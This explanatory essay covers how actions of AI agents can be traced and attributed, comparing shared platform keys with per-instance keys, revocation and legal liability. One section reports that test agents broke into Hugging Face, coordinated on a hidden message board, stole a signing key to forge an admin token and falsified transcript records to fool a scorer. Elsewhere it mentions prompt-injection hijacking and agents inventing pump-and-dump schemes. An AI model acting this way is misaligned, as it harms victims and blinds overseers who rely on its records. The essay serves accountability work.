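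To check signatures after the platform has retired its key, an investigator needs an archived copy of the key and the reason the platform retired it. Routine replacement doesn't weaken older signatures, but if someone stole the key, the investigator has to establish when. A thief can backdate a request, so the shop's arrival log is better evidence of the time than the date in the request. A timestamp from an independent service is better still, since the shop could have edited its own log.

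### Matching logs under a platform key

With a platform key, the shop has to give its evidence to the platform and ask it to find the instance.

Tracing an action to one instance is easy if the platform logged each signature with the instance that requested it, although two instances can sometimes produce identical signatures. Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same key and input, and Web Bot Auth timestamps are in whole seconds. If the signature covers only the required minimum, two instances that share a key and contact the same shop in the same second can therefore get the same signature. Including a nonce (a one-time number) in each signature's parameters prevents this.

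A platform that didn't log signatures has to match its ordinary traffic logs by time, target and content. The expected number of innocent requests that also fit is

other candidates = requests per second × length of the time window × share of traffic that looks the same.

The platform sends 5,000 requests a second. Suppose 1% of them go to this shop and 2% of those reach its payment page. If the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, the window is four seconds long.

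| What the platform's log records | Other candidates in a 4-second window | Other candidates in a 1-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Time and website | 200 | 50 |
| Time, website and page | 4 | 1 |

When the clocks disagree, even the most detailed of these logs leaves about five possible senders for an order. The investigator can avoid relying on the shop's clock by using the time inside the signature, which comes from the platform. But that time is rounded to a second, so on average one innocent request will still match. If the shop's clock is wrong by a constant amount, the investigator can also shift all 180 of the shop's arrival times by the same amount until the gaps between orders line up with those in the platform's log.

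Repetition makes the guilty instance much easier to identify, because it fits all 180 orders, while an agent that makes one honest purchase fits only a few. An attacker could keep any one instance from standing out by using 180 instances for one order each. The customer would still stand out, because its instances would be among the candidates for every order, whereas an innocent customer with 5% of the similar traffic would appear by chance for about 33 of the 180. If the attacker instead ran 30 copies that all tested cards at full speed, each four-second window would contain about 20 of their orders, so the platform could identify the customer but might not be able to tell which copy placed which order.

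The shop can't repeat this analysis without the logs. It could test the platform by including a few requests from its own account on the platform and checking whether they are traced correctly. That would expose careless record-keeping, but a platform that wanted to protect one client could answer the test cases honestly and misreport the rest.

### Grouping requests by instance key

With two-level signing, the shop sorts the orders by public key and finds that one key signed all 180. It can identify the instance by that key without asking the platform, and see which other pages the instance opened. Similar traffic from other agents doesn't affect the result. Clock error matters only for checking that the token was still valid.

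Instance keys work less well if the attacker spreads the orders over 180 instances. The shop would see 180 keys with one order each, and the signatures wouldn't connect the orders unless the tokens also contained a deployment label. A customer key would connect them immediately.

The shop still doesn't know whose instance it was. It sends the platform the public key and a signed order, and the platform looks up a single entry in its key-to-instance record.

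### From the instance to the customer

The platform should retrieve the configuration as it stood at 14:00, since the customer may have changed it afterwards. The transcript can then show where the card numbers came from. If they were in the customer's instructions, the customer or someone using its account supplied them. If they first appeared on a web page, an outsider may have planted them. An end user may also have typed them in, and the platform may then need the customer's records to find that person.

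The investigator should compare the transcript with the signed orders. If the shop has 180 signed orders but the transcript contains only 40, the transcript is incomplete or another program used the key, perhaps after copying it.

If an investigation starts late, the transcript may already be gone. A cardholder may not notice a small charge until the monthly statement, long after a 20-minute instance has ended, and a platform may delete transcripts within weeks because they are large and sensitive. The key-to-instance record is small enough to keep for years, but without the transcript it identifies only the deployment and the customer, not why the agent acted.

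The platform can look up the customer's name but may refuse to give it to a shop without a court order. The shop should therefore immediately ask the platform to preserve the records. The platform can block the agent while the legal request is pending.

### Records that outsiders can believe

An investigation becomes harder when the evidence belongs to several organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, classifies deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules; in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Only in the first does one party control the whole system. A shop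 that has no contract with the platform can't inspect the platform's logs, so it needs another reason to trust them.

A tamper-evident log provides part of the evidence needed to trace an action to one instance. Each entry includes a digest of the previous entry, so changing one entry alters every later digest. The platform regularly gives the newest digest to outsiders. Publishing a 32-byte digest every minute would take about 46 KB a day. The platform could not then change the record of who owned a key at 14:00 without contradicting a digest that others already held.

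The shop can check one entry without the whole log. If the platform combines the digests in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value remains, 22 digests (about 700 bytes) are enough to prove that an entry is among a day's 2.16 million. In place of the customer's number, the entry can contain a digest of that number combined with a random value. The shop learns nothing from this digest until the platform reveals both values, and the platform can't substitute another customer.

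The platform can still write a false entry or leave one out. It can also show the shop and a regulator different versions of the log unless they compare the digests they received.

Records signed by each participant make a false account harder to construct, because no single party writes all of it.

| Participant | What it signs | What the signature helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The deployment's configuration and instructions | The platform invented them |
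| Platform | The token for the instance key | The platform chose a culprit after the complaint |
| Instance | Each order | The shop altered the order |
| Shop | A receipt with the order's digest and arrival time | The shop changed its account of when the order arrived |

These records are most persuasive when parties with opposing interests have signed matching accounts. As with two-level signing, they add little if the platform also holds the customer's and the instance's keys. Receipts also require shops to do extra work for agents they don't know.

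### Attribution after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company could tell from its own records whose agents were responsible. The dates here come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
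| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI recognises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

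Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack by an "autonomous agent framework" that worked through many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. Despite this data, Hugging Face could not name the operator or the model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this account "the victim's view".

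Hugging Face later rebuilt the sequence in more detail, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It recovered about 17,600 actions from the logs of a sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The shop's platform would have to do the same kind of matching, but here the victim did it and still couldn't identify the agents' owner. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Later investigators counted about 700 attacking agents, so the clusters can't have corresponded one-to-one with agents.

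The companies made the connection by matching traces that each had found. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in a third party's account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. None of these clues was a signature, and an attacker could have planted any one of them, but together they were strong evidence. The companies could put them together only because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

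### How investigators counted the agents

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

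The figures of 1,200 and 700 rest on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The figure of 1,200 comes from a text search that found 1,196 transcripts containing the board's address followed by the two letters with which messages began. For the 700, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. This second figure therefore depends on the model's judgement and on a broad definition of taking part. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that it made errors and that they could not rule out deception.

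They also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages, the probable author of six more, and no author for the last one. Because they sampled only 100 messages, the true share of messages whose authors were in the transcripts could be as low as about 95%.

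The test had already revealed gaps in an earlier set of records. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 messages about the attack, the researchers could trace only three to those transcripts, though OpenAI later identified who wrote six. The researchers asked for a more complete set and received it. A shop or a court could test a platform's records the same way, by picking requests at random and asking for the matching entries.

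Other parts of the reconstruction were less exact:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The researchers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as when it ran a command that prints the date.
- Agents chose their own names on the board. The researchers at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.
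- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because some environments had reset and wiped recent entries.
- At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The falsifications the researchers found were small experiments meant to mislead the test's automated scorer, and the researchers found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human investigators. Still, the agents had tampered with the software that ran their commands, so even a transcript stored out of their reach could contain a false account of what a command did.

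### What instance keys could have shown

Hugging Face needed to know which company was running the agents. A platform key would have been enough to identify the company if the agents had signed their requests with it, but they had no reason to. They logged in with access tokens that belonged to Hugging Face users and had leaked onto the internet, including 14 from one public dataset. Hugging Face's access records would have pointed to those users.

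OpenAI could have made a gateway at the edge of its network sign every outgoing request. The signatures would have identified requests sent directly to Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes several indirect routes. The agents sent traffic through someone else's application on Modal, a cloud service, and through a public tool that takes screenshots of websites. Those services would have made new requests without OpenAI's signature. On Hugging Face's compromised machines, a script fetched and ran new commands every five seconds, so many harmful actions came from Hugging Face's own computers.

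Instance keys would have been more useful inside OpenAI. The message board was hidden in an internal store of software packages, which many research agents accessed with the same credential until early July. If the store had required each agent to sign with its own key, the store's log could have linked every message to an agent and a time, and the researchers would not have had to search transcripts to find out which agent wrote it. They would still have had to read what each agent did to decide whether it joined the attack.

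Such a log would have been reliable only while the agents couldn't control the system that issued the keys. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package store used to sign access tokens. They made themselves an administrator token, and the store accepted it. If they had stolen a key that certified instance keys, they could have created valid keys in other agents' names.

Tracing each request to one instance would also not have fully explained a joint attack. One agent found the 14 tokens and posted them on the board, others used them, and coordinating agents handed out work. The signature on a harmful request would identify only its sender. To find the agents that supplied the token or proposed the step, an investigator would also need the messages between agents.

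### Separating an engineer from an agent on the same laptop

Borrowed credentials also cause misattribution in ordinary work. When a coding agent on an engineer's laptop uses the engineer's cloud login, the cloud provider's log attributes the agent's actions to the engineer. In December 2026, Steele demonstrated a way to distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's on Amazon's cloud (*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*).

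Before a small program on the laptop obtains the cloud credentials, it looks for signs that an agent started it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex leave a session or thread number in the settings they pass to other programs. The program reports what it finds to an identity server, which signs a token naming the user and, if there is one, the agent and its session. Amazon's cloud then copies these details into its activity log. Steele's sample entry lists him as the user, Amp as the agent, the session number and the laptop's serial number. If an agent deletes a storage folder, an administrator can look up the session in which it did so.

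An agent could try to replace the small program with one that always reports a human. Steele prevents this with App Attest, a macOS 27 feature that lets a server check that a request came from an unaltered copy of a particular app. The program also ties the encryption of stored credentials to the result of its check, so an agent can't simply read and reuse those issued to the engineer.

The identity server signs all the tokens with one key, so the agent has no key of its own and the token is a form of signed label. The label is only as reliable as the evidence on the laptop. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could start the program with clean settings and hide its connection to it. The log would then attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. An engineer could presumably add a session number by hand to blame an agent, since App Attest verifies the program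 but not the settings it reads. Steele aims to help administrators understand everyday events on laptops they largely trust. He had AI write the code and did not review it closely, so the demonstration shows that the method is possible but not that it is ready for use as evidence in a dispute.

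## Stopping one agent and replacing a stolen key

The instance that tests stolen card numbers will keep placing orders until someone stops it. Ending the program also ends the signatures, unless a thief has copied the key. In that case, the thief can sign from another machine until websites stop accepting the key.

### Stopping an agent whose key is still secret

| Who acts | Platform key | Instance keys in a public directory | Two-level signing |
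|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ends the instance or refuses to sign for it | Ends the instance and removes its key | Ends the instance and issues it no more tokens |
| Customer | Pauses the deployment | Pauses the deployment | Pauses the deployment, or switches off its own device if the agent runs there |
| Website | Blocks the platform's URL, and with it every customer | Blocks one key | Blocks one key or label |

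With a platform key, every request needs a signature from the platform's signing component, so the platform can stop signing for an instance without shutting it down, which preserves its memory for investigators. An instance that holds its own key can sign for as long as it runs. Under any arrangement, the platform should also pause the deployment, or its software may automatically start a replacement that continues testing cards.

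Instance keys help the shop more than they help the platform. The shop can block the key behind the 180 orders without waiting for the platform to answer its complaint. The block fails when the customer starts another instance with a new key, so a label for the whole deployment would be more useful. Under a platform key, a shop that doesn't want to block all of the platform's customers has to identify the orders by other signs, such as a shared delivery address.

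If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, the platform can't stop it and can only refuse to issue its next token. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep signing for up to an hour.

A hijacked agent that can read its own key may have sent it to the attacker. The platform should therefore treat the key as stolen unless a separate component or secure hardware held it.

### What a thief can sign

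| Stolen key | What the thief can sign | When websites stop accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key | Requests in the platform's name | When they refresh their copies of the key directory |
| Customer key | Requests in one customer's name | When they refresh their copies of the key directory |
| Instance key with a 20-minute certificate | Requests in one instance's name | At most 20 minutes after the theft |
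| Platform key under two-level signing | Tokens for any number of new keys, under any label | When they refresh their copies of the platform's keys |

Two-level signing makes the platform key easier to guard, but it fails if someone steals that key. Like a dishonest platform, the thief can certify their own key under the travel agency's label and use it to order rooms. The thief also chooses the token's expiry date, so websites should refuse tokens with unusually long lifetimes.

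The platform may not notice the theft, because the thief sends forged requests directly to the websites. The first sign may be a complaint about a token the platform has no record of issuing.

### Removing a stolen key from the directory

Under Web Bot Auth, a platform can respond to a stolen key only by removing it from its directory. Meunier and Major state that removal is not revocation and that their draft defines no way to revoke a key. A website keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, so a removed key can keep working for up to a day. If sites fetch the directory at random times, the key works for 12 more hours on average.

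A platform with a single key can choose a much shorter cache time. If 10,000 websites refreshed a 200-byte directory every five minutes, the platform would answer about 33 requests and send about 7 KB of key data each second. But even a short cache time doesn't guarantee quick removal of a stolen key. Sites must keep their stored keys when a fetch fails, so a thief who knocked the directory offline could use the stolen key for longer. Some sites may also get their keys from a list that another company republishes, and would have to wait for that company to update it.

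Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes limit how long someone can reuse a copied signed request, but a thief with the key can sign new requests with new dates.

The platform may be able to speed up removal by switching to a new key immediately. A site that receives a request with an unfamiliar key may fetch the directory again and replace its old copy, which adds the new key and removes the stolen one. This would work best at sites that the platform's agents visit often, but the draft doesn't require the extra fetch. Sites that skip it can't verify honest requests until their copies expire.

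The platform could avoid that interruption by listing a spare public key in advance and keeping the matching private key offline. But sites that already had the spare key would have no reason to fetch the directory, so they would accept the stolen key for longer. Meunier and Major also advise platforms to list only keys in active use.

A website that learns of the theft can reject the stolen key by its identifier and still accept the platform's other keys. Once the honest agents have switched to a new key, this blocks only the thief. The protocol doesn't provide a way to warn sites of a theft, so the platform has to contact them itself. It should probably start with the filtering companies, which check signatures for many sites.

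Customers can do little about a stolen platform key except pause their agents and warn the sites they use. If the stolen key was held on a customer's own device, the customer should report it so that the platform can stop issuing tokens for that device.

### Revocation lists and short lifetimes

A revocation list names keys or certificates that verifiers should reject before they expire. Under two-level signing, the platform could list stolen tokens by number. If it revoked one token in 10,000, it would add 216 entries a day. The platform can remove an entry when the token expires, so with one-hour tokens the list would hold only about nine at a time. But sites would have to fetch the list often, and a site that couldn't reach it would have to choose between refusing every token and possibly accepting a stolen one.

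Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is usable, even if the platform keeps no revocation list. If a thief copies an instance key at a random moment during a certificate's 20-minute life, he can use it for ten minutes on average. With the example platform's one-hour tokens, a key stolen from a typical running instance stays usable for another 40 to 60 minutes.

The 20-minute limit holds only if the thief can't renew the certificate. If the platform renews it for anyone who holds the old key, the thief can keep renewing it, so the platform should check the software again before each renewal. A thief who still controls the instance could also copy each new key. Websites can extend the thief's access by mistake if they issue a session credential that outlasts the certificate.

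Another advantage of expiry is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Removal and revocation lists help only after someone discovers the theft, which can take weeks.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key for weeks before anyone noticed. The main account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, were assessed to be affiliated with the Chinese state. They used the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to forge access tokens, the credentials its email service used to identify users. They broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

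Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process was linked to a major outage. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing consumer and business keys at a shared address without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, the intruders could have opened almost any account on the service. An agent platform that lists its token-signing key alongside other keys runs a similar risk if websites accept any listed key for any purpose.

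The State Department discovered the intrusion using a detailed access log that few other victims had paid for, and alerted Microsoft on 16 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also says Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on 26 June. Microsoft also had to clear stored data from other systems so that they would stop accepting credentials derived from the key. Websites that store a record of which agent tokens they have checked would need to clear it too.

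Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with the stolen key, so investigators could tell that any new signature made with it was a forgery. An agent platform could detect forgeries the same way after switching keys, by asking websites to report any new request signed with the old one.

By the time the Board finished its review, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses but had not established how the intruders obtained the key. A platform that doesn't know how its key was stolen can't be sure that the replacement is safe. The Board recommends logging all access to signing keys and keeping the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

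Several of its other recommendations bear on the choice between shared and separate keys:

- Replace keys automatically and often, for example monthly.
- Use separate keys for individual customers, to limit what a thief can reach.
- Tie each token to a particular request or session, so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere.
- Record every token issued, and accept only tokens in the record.

According to the Board, at least one major cloud provider already follows each of these practices. Oracle, for example, requires every customer to have its own key pair for signing requests, which suggests that customer keys are practical for a large platform. The last measure would be harder to apply to agents because, as the Board notes, outside services can't use it. A hotel, for instance, has no access to the platform's record.

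This difference also limits the comparison between Microsoft and an agent platform. Microsoft both issued the tokens and ran the email service that accepted them, so it could search its own logs for forgeries and block them. An agent platform has to rely on thousands of independent websites to do both, so misuse of a stolen key could be harder to detect and stop.

The direct harm would usually be smaller, however. Microsoft's tokens gave access to private mailboxes, but an agent platform's signature only identifies who sent a request. A thief could exploit the platform's reputation and make someone else look guilty, but he couldn't enter a customer's account unless the website treated the signature as a login.

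### Android's move away from shared keys

Android phones have a longer history of problems with shared keys. Their secure hardware uses attestation keys to sign statements about a phone's security, which services such as digital car keys rely on. Google required manufacturers to install a batch key on every device with Android 8.0 or later (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Phones shared these keys to protect privacy, because a unique key would have identified the phone. A copy of Google's requirements in Unplugged's *9 11 keys and credentials* suggests one key per 100,000 units of a model.

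Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that if Google revokes a leaked key, every legitimate phone that shares it fails the check, but leaving the key in use lets anyone with a copy make a modified phone appear genuine. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that revocation would leave a phone's owner unable to use the services that depended on the key. A-SIT Plus doesn't say how many phones this has affected.

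The harm to innocent owners can also delay revocation. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says the company typically revokes leaked keys within several days, but that the scale of the impact affects the timing. An agent platform might hesitate for the same reason if revoking its only key would interrupt service for 1,000 customers.

Google first replaced the standard key revocation systems, which Barnes and Willden found too inflexible, with a single public list. The list contains only keys with a problem and marks each as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. A similar list would let an agent platform suspend a key while it investigated a suspected theft.

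*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes how Google then changed the way phones get their keys. Each phone generates a permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends the public key to Google. When the phone goes online, it generates separate attestation keys and uses the permanent key to sign a request for certificates for them. These certificates generally last up to two months. The permanent and attestation keys resemble Hardt's durable and ephemeral keys for agents. Google can now refuse certificates to phones with compromised software and revoke a single phone's key without affecting others.

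The costs of the change fell on several groups:

- Manufacturers have to supply a public key for every phone. A copy of the design notes hosted by the e Foundation describes an alternative in which they certify the phones themselves, but their factories must first pass a security audit.
- Google has to run an online service that renews the certificates.
- Services that check attestations may have to update their software to handle longer certificate chains. They also needed to accept a new root certificate, which phones using the new system have relied on exclusively since 10 April 2026, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*.

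The change also took longer than planned. Bires announced in 2022 that the new system would be mandatory in Android 13, but Google now says the phones that support only the new system are those launching with Android 16. Older phones with factory-installed keys can't replace those keys.

An agent platform could recover from a leak more easily because it can give its signing component a new key within minutes. Honest customers would face a temporary interruption rather than be left with a phone that permanently fails the check.

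Google also designed Android's new system with a different aim from instance keys, separating its servers so that it can't link an attestation key to the phone that requested it. An agent platform that copied this feature would have no record of which key belongs to which instance, so it couldn't trace a harmful request to the instance that sent it.

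## Deciding who answers for a malicious action

Finding the instance that tested stolen cards on the online shop doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent at all, but the same 180 signed orders could have four different causes:

- The customer told the agent to test the cards.
- A third party hijacked the agent, for instance through hidden text on a web page.
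- The model did it without anyone asking.
- A thief, or an insider at the platform, used the signing key.

The signatures are valid in all four cases. The table compares a platform key with instance keys under two-level signing, and it assumes that the platform hosts the agents. An instance's token may or may not include a customer label.

| Cause | Key | Whom the shop can name | Who holds the main evidence | Who can credibly deny the act |
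|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's instruction | Platform key | The platform | The platform | The customer |
| Customer's instruction | Instance key | One instance, and the customer if the token has a label | The platform | The customer, but only by disputing specific records |
| Hijacking | Platform key | The platform | The platform, and whoever hosts the web page | The attacker and the customer |
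| Hijacking | Instance key | One instance, perhaps its customer | The platform, and whoever hosts the web page | The attacker; the customer has more to explain |
| Model's own behaviour | Platform key | The platform | The platform and the model's developer | The customer |
| Model's own behaviour | Instance key | One instance, perhaps its customer | The platform and the model's developer | The platform and the developer, by pointing to the customer |
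| Stolen or misused key | Platform key | The platform | The platform | The thief and every customer |
| Stolen or misused key | Instance key | An innocent instance, perhaps its customer | The platform | The thief; the customer only with the platform's help |

### How each party can deny the act

A guilty customer can deny responsibility more easily under a platform key than under an instance key. The platform's signature could belong to any of the 1,000 customers, so the customer can say that the platform's log is wrong or that the platform is protecting someone else. An innocent customer would say the same. With an instance key, the customer has to dispute something more specific, such as the entry that links the key to its deployment. It could also claim that an outsider broke into its account, but the platform can check that claim against its records of login times and configuration changes.

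When a third party hijacks the agent, no arrangement of keys can identify the attacker, because the attacker signed nothing. The transcript may show the web page that contained the hidden text, and the page's host may know who uploaded it. But a dishonest customer can fake a hijacking by planting the text on its own page and sending its agent there, which would produce a transcript like a real victim's. It helps to check whether the page also hijacked other customers' agents. The platform can do this under either arrangement, but the shop can do it only if the tokens have customer labels.

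The model may also misbehave by itself. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites research in which agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, pushing up a share's price before selling, without being asked to. Such a fault is hard to recognise from a single case. If one instance in 100,000 started testing cards unprompted, the example platform, which starts 2.16 million instances a day, would have about 22 cases daily. An average customer would have one case every 46 days and could easily mistake it for an error in its own instructions.

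With a platform key, the shop would at least complain to a company that can see the whole pattern. With instance keys, each complaint might go to a different customer, who wouldn't know about the others. Instance keys can help expose the fault if shops compare complaints and find that they involve many unrelated customers, but this again requires customer labels.

A stolen key produces the most misleading evidence. If it is a platform key, the shop blames the platform, which was at least responsible for guarding it, but if it is an instance key, the shop blames an instance that did nothing, and perhaps its customer too. The platform's records may show that the instance was idle at the time, but an investigator would see the same records if somebody at the platform had deleted the transcript entry. An insider who can issue tokens may choose which customer to incriminate.

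In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) list an owner disowning an agent's actions among the threats that an identity system should prevent. In their design, a person signs a time-limited delegation to the agent, which ties its actions to that person. They call the result "non-repudiable liability", but a signed delegation doesn't show that the owner ordered the card tests. They also exclude stolen employee credentials from their scope, so their design doesn't settle a dispute about whether an insider used the key.

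### Making the platform answer first

A shared key lets the shop pursue one obvious party, the platform. The platform probably has money, and its contract with the guilty customer may let it recover what it pays. The shop would find it much harder to pursue a customer that gave a false name and has already closed its account.

If the platform has to pay, it also has a reason to check its customers. Suppose ten of its 1,000 customers are fraudsters who would each cause $20,000 of harm. A check costs $50 per customer and catches half of the fraudsters.

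| | Cost of checks | Harm prevented | Gain to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform pays for the harm | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| The platform passes every claim to the customer | $50,000 | $100,000 | A loss of $50,000 |

The checks are worth their cost in both rows, but a platform has a financial reason to carry them out only if it pays for the harm or, in some cases, if a large website threatens to block it. A platform that pays for the harm would still owe $100,000 for the five fraudsters it missed. If it spread that and the cost of the checks over all its customers, each would pay $150, including the careful ones. It might also turn away small or unfamiliar customers.

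The signature alone doesn't create this incentive. Even if the platform is the only party the shop can name, it doesn't necessarily owe the shop money, and it can answer the complaint by naming a customer. That customer usually can't see the platform's records either, and may lose its account before it can reply.

The platform's interest in the outcome makes this worse. It may have to compensate the shop and repair its own product if the model was at fault, but may owe nothing if the fault was in the customer's instructions. A transcript often supports either reading. An instruction to "find out which of these cards work" could come from a thief or from a company checking its staff's expired cards.

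An accused customer can protect itself to some extent by keeping signed copies of its configurations. Its invoices may help too, because a platform that bills by running time should have charged for the instance it now blames. Contracts could also make the platform pay whenever it can't produce a record that it had committed to before the complaint. Platforms would then have a reason to keep good records, because losing logs would be treated the same as hiding them.

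### Passing the blame to the customer

Instance keys can spare the other 999 customers, and a customer that knows its agents are identifiable has more reason to supervise them. If the customer gave the harmful instruction, instance keys produce the better result.

The same precision can help a platform avoid paying for harm its product causes. Its terms of service could make each customer responsible for everything signed by that customer's instances. Customers would then be charged for each of the 22 daily failures in the example, and the platform would have little financial reason to fix the model. The shop never agreed to these terms, so they don't bind it. It could still claim against the platform if the law made the platform liable, but it would have to prove a fault in a system it can't inspect.

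Recording the model's version beside each instance key would make this harder to hide. If failures rose sharply after an update, customers or a regulator could see that the update was the likely cause. But the platform would have to disclose the figures for all its customers, because no single customer has enough cases to notice the change.

Suing the instance itself is useless because it has no assets to pay compensation with and has usually ended hours before anyone complains. A website can block the instance's key, but by then there is usually no instance left to punish. Identifying the instance helps only as a step towards identifying a person or company.

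### Whom an agent's contract binds

Who is bound by a contract and who is liable for harm are separate legal questions. If the travel agency's agent orders forty rooms, the hotel wants to know whose order it was and who must pay. The card-testing victim wants compensation, not for someone to honour the 180 orders, and compensation usually depends on who caused the damage and who failed to take care.

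UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, deals with the hotel's question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law is a text for countries to copy and has no force until they do. Article 7 has four rules:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
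2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this.
4. Other law decides what consequences follow, including liability.

In its official guide, UNCITRAL explains that the second rule attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The travel agency chose the instructions and wanted the rooms, so the order would normally be attributed to the agency, even though the platform ran the software and signed the request. UNCITRAL notes that the Model Law leaves the agency free to claim against the platform. If the AI agent were hijacked, the travel agency could therefore be bound to the hotel while the platform owed the agency compensation.

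UNCITRAL uses "attribution" more narrowly than computer security engineers do. Article 7 attributes an action to a person rather than to the machine. It doesn't cover authentication, or checking who sent a message. An instance key helps with authentication, and a court applying Article 7 would still have to identify the agent's user.

The hotel and the agency could instead agree in advance that any order under a certain key binds the agency. UNCITRAL says the rules of a platform that both have joined can contain such an agreement. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* comes from a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for this purpose, partly because legislation is likely to take time. Such terms can't help a shop that has no agreement with the agent's customer.

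Article 8, which countries may leave out, could release the agency from the order for forty rooms. It applies if the agency could not reasonably have expected the action and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the agency didn't expect it. UNCITRAL says the article can cover interference by third parties. Both conditions matter here:

- The agency may struggle with the first, because hidden instructions are a well-known danger and the hotel can argue that anyone who deploys an agent should expect them.
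- The choice of key affects the second. If a lasting label shows that the agency has never ordered more than three rooms, the hotel has good reason to question an order for forty. Under a platform key, the order could have come from any of 1,000 customers, including large tour operators, and would look less strange.

A more precise identity therefore gives the hotel better evidence but may also oblige it to notice more.

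For stolen keys, UNCITRAL's guide refers to the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Article 13 lets a recipient rely on a message sent by an unauthorised person if the recipient properly followed a checking procedure that the supposed sender had agreed to, or if the real sender's relationship with the supposed sender gave access to the supposed sender's way of identifying its messages. The second condition would cover a dishonest employee but not an outside thief. The protection ends once the supposed sender has warned the recipient and allowed a reasonable time to react, so a platform that discovers a theft has a legal as well as a practical reason to warn websites.

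### Electronic agents in US law

American law reached a similar position before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

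Section 9 of the Uniform Act covers that condition. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The hotel may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the sender. According to the official comment, an electronic agent is a person's tool, and the rule prevents anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person who operates or programs it.

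On an agent platform, several parties could fit that last phrase. The platform operates the software, its engineers programmed much of it, and the travel agency wrote the instructions. To show that the order was the agency's act, the hotel needs other evidence besides the platform key's signature, such as the platform's records or a payment from the agency. A token that ties the instance key to the agency would help, but the agency could reply that the platform can sign such tokens without the agency's involvement.

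Under section 10 of the Uniform Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the result if the agent offered no chance to correct the error. This protects a traveller who mistypes a date on an automated booking site, but not a business whose own agent made the mistake.

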